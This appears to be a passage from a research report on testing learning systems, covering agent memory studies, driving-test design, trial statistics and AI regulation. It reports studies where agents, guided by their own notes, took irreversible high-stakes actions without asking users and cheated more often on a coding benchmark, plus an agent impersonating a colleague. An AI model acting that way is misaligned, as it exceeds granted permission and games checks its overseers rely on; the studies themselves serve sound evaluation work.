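In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs to find out where such errors begin. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In an example from another dataset, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

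None of the agents' responses removed an error, but this is weak evidence about how often agents recover, because the study included only failed runs and an agent that fixes its error usually succeeds. A tester could measure recovery by introducing the same error into many runs and counting how many still succeed. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough for recovery in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

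### Mistakes that stay in memory

Many agents now carry notes from one task to the next, which lets them learn from experience without changing their parameters. But a wrong note can mislead them repeatedly, much as a wrong label in a replay buffer can repeatedly mislead a model that trains on it.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how such an error can persist after the note that contained it is deleted. An agent writes a faulty rule, follows it on a later task, and stores a record of what it did. That record remains when the rule is deleted, so the agent may write the same rule again when it next looks for lessons in its records.

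The researchers compared four kinds of memory with three models on three sets of simulated tasks. The agents updated their memories over ten rounds of training, and the researchers froze the memories for each test on new tasks. These are the final averages:

| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary rules written for each task | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
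| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |

A simple agent with no such memory averaged 41%, so memory helped overall despite the paper's title. But keeping the rules hurt performance on household tasks, where Llama-4-Scout succeeded 55% of the time when it discarded each rule after use, 27% when it kept them, and 29% with no memory. This fits the proposed cycle but doesn't prove it, since stored rules could also do harm by being too general or by taking up space in the prompt.

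A note can also cause harm when nothing went wrong in the session that produced it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old file, for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes about this, and the researchers loaded the notes into new sessions with high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details. They counted an action as unsafe if it was irreversible and the agent hadn't first asked the user or run an available check.

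| Model | No memory | Transcript of the earlier session | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 10–60% | 35–81% |

The ranges cover both models and several sets of tasks. Everyday tasks were affected about as much as coding ones, although all the notes came from coding. The researchers chose tasks outside the scope of the original permission, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

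Agents also applied harmless lessons from other work too broadly. Notes that agents wrote after correctly updating some outdated software tests raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%. The notes barely affected the newer Claude Fable 5.

Part of the problem arises when the agent writes its notes. Raters judged that 93% of 599 notes about permission described broader permission than the user had stated. But broader notes didn't consistently lead to more unsafe actions, and accurate transcripts also caused harm. Reading an agent's notes therefore can't replace testing its behaviour with and without them.

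### Which of these systems learn during use?

Most of the systems in these tests don't learn during use:

| Systems tested | What changes during use |
|---|---|
| DQN, A2C and PPO on the grid | Parameters |
| Agents trained with robust reinforcement learning | Nothing |
| The 17 robot-control models | Nothing |
| The 15 language models in repeated runs | Nothing |
| Agents that accumulate records or rules | Memory, but not parameters |
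| Agents given notes from earlier sessions | Memory between sessions, but not parameters |

Only the grid experiment changes parameters during use, and it has one small task and one shift per run. The robot models are fixed, so tests on them can't measure the effects of repeated updates. Ruiz and colleagues measured those effects by fine-tuning a similar model on one task after another.

Testing whether errors reproduce themselves is easier with memory than with parameters, because a tester can edit memory directly. The tester could put a false rule into one copy of an agent's memory but not another, then have both copies do the same sequence of tasks. After ten tasks, the tester would delete the false rule but keep the records, and let both copies continue. If the first copy wrote the same rule again more often than the second, the records must have carried the error. Repeating the test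 with reworded instructions and faulty tools would show whether the false rule also made the agent less able to recover.

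## How should a test be designed and read for a safety-relevant system?

The company that retrained its cars' vision system on country roads needs a test that can stop a bad update. The tester has to decide where the system must work, what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. The tester should make these decisions before seeing any results, because a bad score is easy to excuse afterwards.

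### Conditions, failures and shifts

Suppose self-driving cars must brake for people on city streets and country roads, by day and night, in rain and snow, at up to 50 km/h. These operating conditions also need a visibility limit, such as the camera being able to make out a person 60 metres away. A failure is when the car doesn't brake in time for someone in its path. Each encounter with such a person is one trial, however many video frames it lasts.

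When visibility is worse than the limit, the car should detect this and slow down or stop. This needs a separate test, in which the tester gradually covers the lens and counts how often the car continues at normal speed. The tester should also count needless stops, since a car that stops too readily would do well on the first count.

The choice of failure measure matters because two reasonable measures can move in opposite directions. In one of the driving tests by Navarro and colleagues, the Wayformer model's error in predicting final positions was 21% higher on held-out scenes than on familiar ones, but its predicted collision rate was 37% lower. The test had removed irrelevant road users from the held-out scenes, which left fewer for a predicted path to hit, so the lower collision rate probably doesn't mean the predictions were safer.

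Next, the tester lists the shifts the cars may face and estimates how common each one is and how much harm a failure would do. Weather records and driving logs help estimate frequency, and crash records help estimate harm. But driving logs can mislead. If the company keeps its cars off the road in heavy snow, its logs will contain little of it, even if the company plans to lift that restriction next winter.

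The list should include shifts that a camera test can't cover, such as ice that lengthens braking distances. Wibowo and colleagues recommend specifying both what changed and when in any claim of robustness, because a change between training and use tests a system differently from a change while it is running. For example, "robust to snow" would become something like "brakes for people when salt builds up on the lens during a drive, in a version never trained on salted lenses". None of the studies they chose to map onto their taxonomy tested changes in what the agent observes, such as those caused by a dirty lens.

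### Matching severity to the camera

A benchmark severity level such as 3 has no fixed meaning on a road, so the company can define severity by something measurable, such as how much contrast lane markings keep compared with a clean lens. Suppose its winter recordings show that salt on the lens leaves 80% of the normal contrast on a typical day, 50% on one day in 20 and 30% on one day in 1,000. The tester can then simulate salt at those three levels, knowing roughly how often each occurs.

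Two kinds of damage can reduce contrast equally and still affect a network differently, so the simulated salt needs checking against real salt. The company could mount two cameras side by side on one car, salt one lens and keep the other clean. The tester would run the network on the salted footage, then on the clean footage with simulated salt. If the network misses 4% of people with real salt on the lens and 1% with simulated salt, the simulation is too mild or damages the wrong features. The check matters because simulated fog was a poor guide to real fog in Agnihotri and colleagues' comparison.

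### What to hold back

Developers need some corruptions to work with, and the tester needs others that the developers have never used. If the developers train on images taken through a film of salt on the lens, a held-back test with a film of frost is probably too similar. Holding back a whole group would be better, such as everything that completely blocks part of the lens (mud, leaves, a sticker).

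The company can hold back recorded scenes the way Navarro and colleagues did. If it is worried about hidden pedestrians, it could score each scene by how much of the pedestrian is out of sight and hold back the top 15%.

With a sequential learner, the company has to make this split before the first round of training, because a scene that an earlier version trained on is no longer new to later versions, even after it has left the replay buffer.

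### Average, worst-case and harm-weighted scores

Let w be the share of encounters that happen in a condition, r the miss rate in that condition, and h the harm done by a typical miss. The three scores are:

- average = Σ w · r
- worst case = the largest r
- harm-weighted = Σ w · r · h

The table shows invented results for three versions of the vision system, in misses per 10,000 encounters. A real company would need far lower rates. Version A is the current one, version B has had the country-road update, and version C was trained with a different method.

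| Condition | Share of encounters | Harm per miss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 1 | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Rain | 12% | 2 | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Night | 7% | 2 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Snow with a salted lens | 1% | 5 | 50 | 300 | 40 |
| Average | | | 13.0 | 10.2 | 30.8 |
| Worst case | | | 50 | 300 | 40 |
| Harm-weighted | | | 19.5 | 25.4 | 38.8 |

Which version is better depends on the score. On average, the update reduced misses by 22%, although it made the cars six times as likely to miss someone in snow. Snow is too rare to affect the average much, but it accounts for 59% of version B's harm.

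Version C has the best worst-case score, although it is mediocre everywhere and misses three times as many people overall as B. The worst-case score also gets worse as the tester divides the conditions more finely. With 50 conditions, 100 trials in each and a true miss rate of 1% throughout, there is about a 60% chance that at least one condition will show a miss rate of 4% or more by luck.

A has the better harm-weighted score, but B would have it if a miss in snow were less than about 2.6 times as harmful as one in daylight. A company could therefore decide which one scores better by choosing the weights after seeing the results.

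Setting a separate limit for each condition avoids much of this. Suppose the limits are 15 misses per 10,000 in daylight, 25 in rain, 35 at night and 60 in snow. B fails in snow, C fails in everything except snow, and A passes them all. The harm-weighted score is still useful for choosing between versions that pass every limit. Effective robustness can help explain why B got worse in snow, but the release decision depends on how often the cars would fail.

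### Right once or right every time

An average can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but might change the names or the layout.

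Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from them would all be right is:

- C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. A model with five right answers out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but this formula gives it only 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies the results for the four questions in a family, which gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

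| Model | Single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strictest score. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, that score would have been 61%. The actual score was higher because errors clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A tester needs many different situations to find consistent failures, and repeated trials to find intermittent ones.

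Small variations between questions also mattered. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three questions combined, so a test that used only one of those three would have nearly missed the problem. Similarly, a staged crossing with one cyclist, one jacket and one angle is a weak test of whether a car brakes for cyclists.

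Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while they were building the benchmark, so these scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. The scores also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody answered the same question repeatedly or tried all four versions.

About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, its strictest score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

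The benchmark counts a refusal to answer as a failure. Without refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% on the strictest measure instead of 63.0%. Counting refusals as failures suits harmless questions, but a driving test should count needless stops separately from failures to detect people, since they do different amounts of harm.

### How many trials are enough?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if a car gets through 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n trials with no failures is about 3/n.

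A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. With 100,000 such encounters a month, the fleet could miss up to 100 people. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, which is rarely possible with staged crossings.

Demanding a perfect run also rejects many good systems. The tester can allow a few failures in exchange for more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed for a 0.1% bound | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
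|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 92% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 99% |

The difference grows when a system is tested in several conditions. A system that fails 0.01% of the time in each of four conditions has a 30% chance of passing all four tests if they allow no failures, but a 97% chance if each test allows three.

The tester must choose a row before starting. Suppose the tester plans for 3,000 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,740. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

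The bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in the sample. If 1% of encounters happen in snow, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 30 snowy ones. Even if the system fails in none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate in snow is about 10%. The tester should therefore sample each important condition separately, then weight the results by how often each condition really occurs to calculate the average failure rate.

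### Corrupted copies are not independent trials

A tester could get 3,000 results from 40 images by applying 15 corruptions to each at five severities. But every copy of an image shows the same person in the same place. If the network can easily recognise that person, it may get all 75 copies right, which is little evidence of how well it recognises anyone else.

The cautious approach is to treat each original image as one trial that fails if any of its copies fails. Forty images without a failure then give an upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.1% that comes from counting every copy as a separate trial.

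If the tester knows how strongly results for copies of the same image are correlated, a less severe correction is possible. With m copies of each image and a correlation of ρ, the results are worth roughly this many independent trials:

- total results / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

For the best 12 models, Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between questions in the same family. If copies of an image had a correlation of 0.20, the 3,000 results would be equivalent to about 190 independent trials, and a run without failures would give a bound of about 1.6%. Copies of one image are probably more alike than those questions were, so the true bound would be higher. The tester would have to estimate the correlation from earlier tests, because a run without failures contains no information about it.

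Video has the same problem. A ten-second clip at ten frames a second has 100 frames, but it is still one encounter. Clips from one snowy afternoon on one street also have a lot in common, so it is better to spread the trials over different days, streets and cars.

### Using the same test again

Developers who see which encounters a version failed will naturally try to fix those. The next score then partly measures how well they have fixed the test. Even picking the best score from several versions is enough to mislead. Suppose the company tries 20 versions that each fail 0.1% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. (Similar versions share many errors, so the real chance would be lower.)

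The company can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk among the attempts. If it decides in advance to allow up to 20 attempts, each must complete about 6,000 trials without a failure, instead of 3,000. The tester can reuse the same 6,000 encounters until a version passes, as long as the developers learn only that each earlier version failed. Once the developers have seen the failed encounters, the correction no longer holds and the tester needs new encounters.

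Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. The car company could similarly collect new encounters for each update, use them to decide whether to release it, and give developers the old ones for finding faults.

Test data can also end up in the training data of a model that learns in sequence. If a car uploads footage of a crossing staged for a test, the company may train the next version on it without anyone noticing. The tester should give the training team a list of test locations and times to exclude, and search the replay buffer for matching footage before every test.

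### After every update

The tests have to cover every earlier task again, as well as the new one. If the system uses confidence to decide when to slow down, the company should recalibrate that confidence first, since an update can reduce coverage with little change in accuracy. The software must also drive during part of the test, in simulation and on a track, because its steering affects the input it receives next.

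With four conditions and 7,750 trials in each, every update needs 31,000 encounters. Most would have to be simulated. The company could repeat a few hundred, chosen at random, on a track to check that the simulated car and the real one fail in the same encounters.

The tester should run the old and new versions on the same encounters. Suppose each version fails three of the 7,750 encounters in snow, with no failures in common. The update has then introduced three new failures, even though the totals match. If all three involve cyclists coming from the left, the tester should stage more encounters of that kind before release.

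If the cars keep learning on the road, there is no finished version to test. One solution is to let a background copy learn while the approved version drives, and to switch to the copy only after it passes the test. The approved version's test results can also go out of date, for example when a town changes its road markings, so keeping an old version isn't necessarily the safe choice.

### What the law requires

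Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will impose legal duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in certain products. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must:

- design the system for an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, with consistent performance throughout its lifecycle
- declare its accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions
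- make it "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies
- if it keeps learning in use, eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed into later inputs

The last duty addresses a problem close to that of a model training on its own wrong predictions. Article 15 makes backup systems optional. It sets no failure rate, severity or confidence level, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

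None of these duties had taken effect by December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

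Most systems on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Whether a sequential learner among them must comply therefore depends largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change, which the amendment doesn't define. Under a separate rule in Article 43 of the Act, changes to a learning system don't count as a "substantial modification" if the provider planned them before the first conformity assessment and documented them.

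The car company wouldn't fall directly under Article 15, because the Act leaves such requirements to sector law for some products, including motor vehicles. The Commission must still take those requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle rules.

For cars that do all the driving, the more relevant rules are those a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its test environments are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after release. The driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

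One of the two sets of rules, a regulation for approving vehicles, was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months.

According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts of these rules relied more on safety management, monitoring and a safety case than on strict pass/fail tests, so the rules don't provide a ready-made test like the one above. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The company would have to justify its own limits. For example, if competent drivers fail to brake in time in one of every 10,000 snowy encounters, showing that the car does no worse would take about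 30,000 trials without a failure.

### What guidance and standards advise

US medical-device law lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one, but must by law stay within the plan. The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will retrain, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks.

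This suits sequential learners because the manufacturer must choose its tests and limits before it knows how an update will perform. The car company could write a similar plan for itself, which might allow monthly retraining on new footage with the same network design but require a full review if the company replaced the camera.

US guidance for automated driving is at an earlier stage. In October, NHTSA (2026) listed possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, advanced testing methods and continuous safety monitoring after release.

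Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Three are especially relevant to the car:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their software.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that can't pick out a cyclist in snow. It asks developers to look for unknown dangerous situations as well as to test known ones.
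- ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

Another series, ISO/IEC 24029, covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks in general. Following a standard creates a legal presumption that a system complies with Article 15 only if the EU has adopted it as a harmonised standard and cited it in its Official Journal, so following an ISO standard isn't enough by itself. Delays in preparing harmonised standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.
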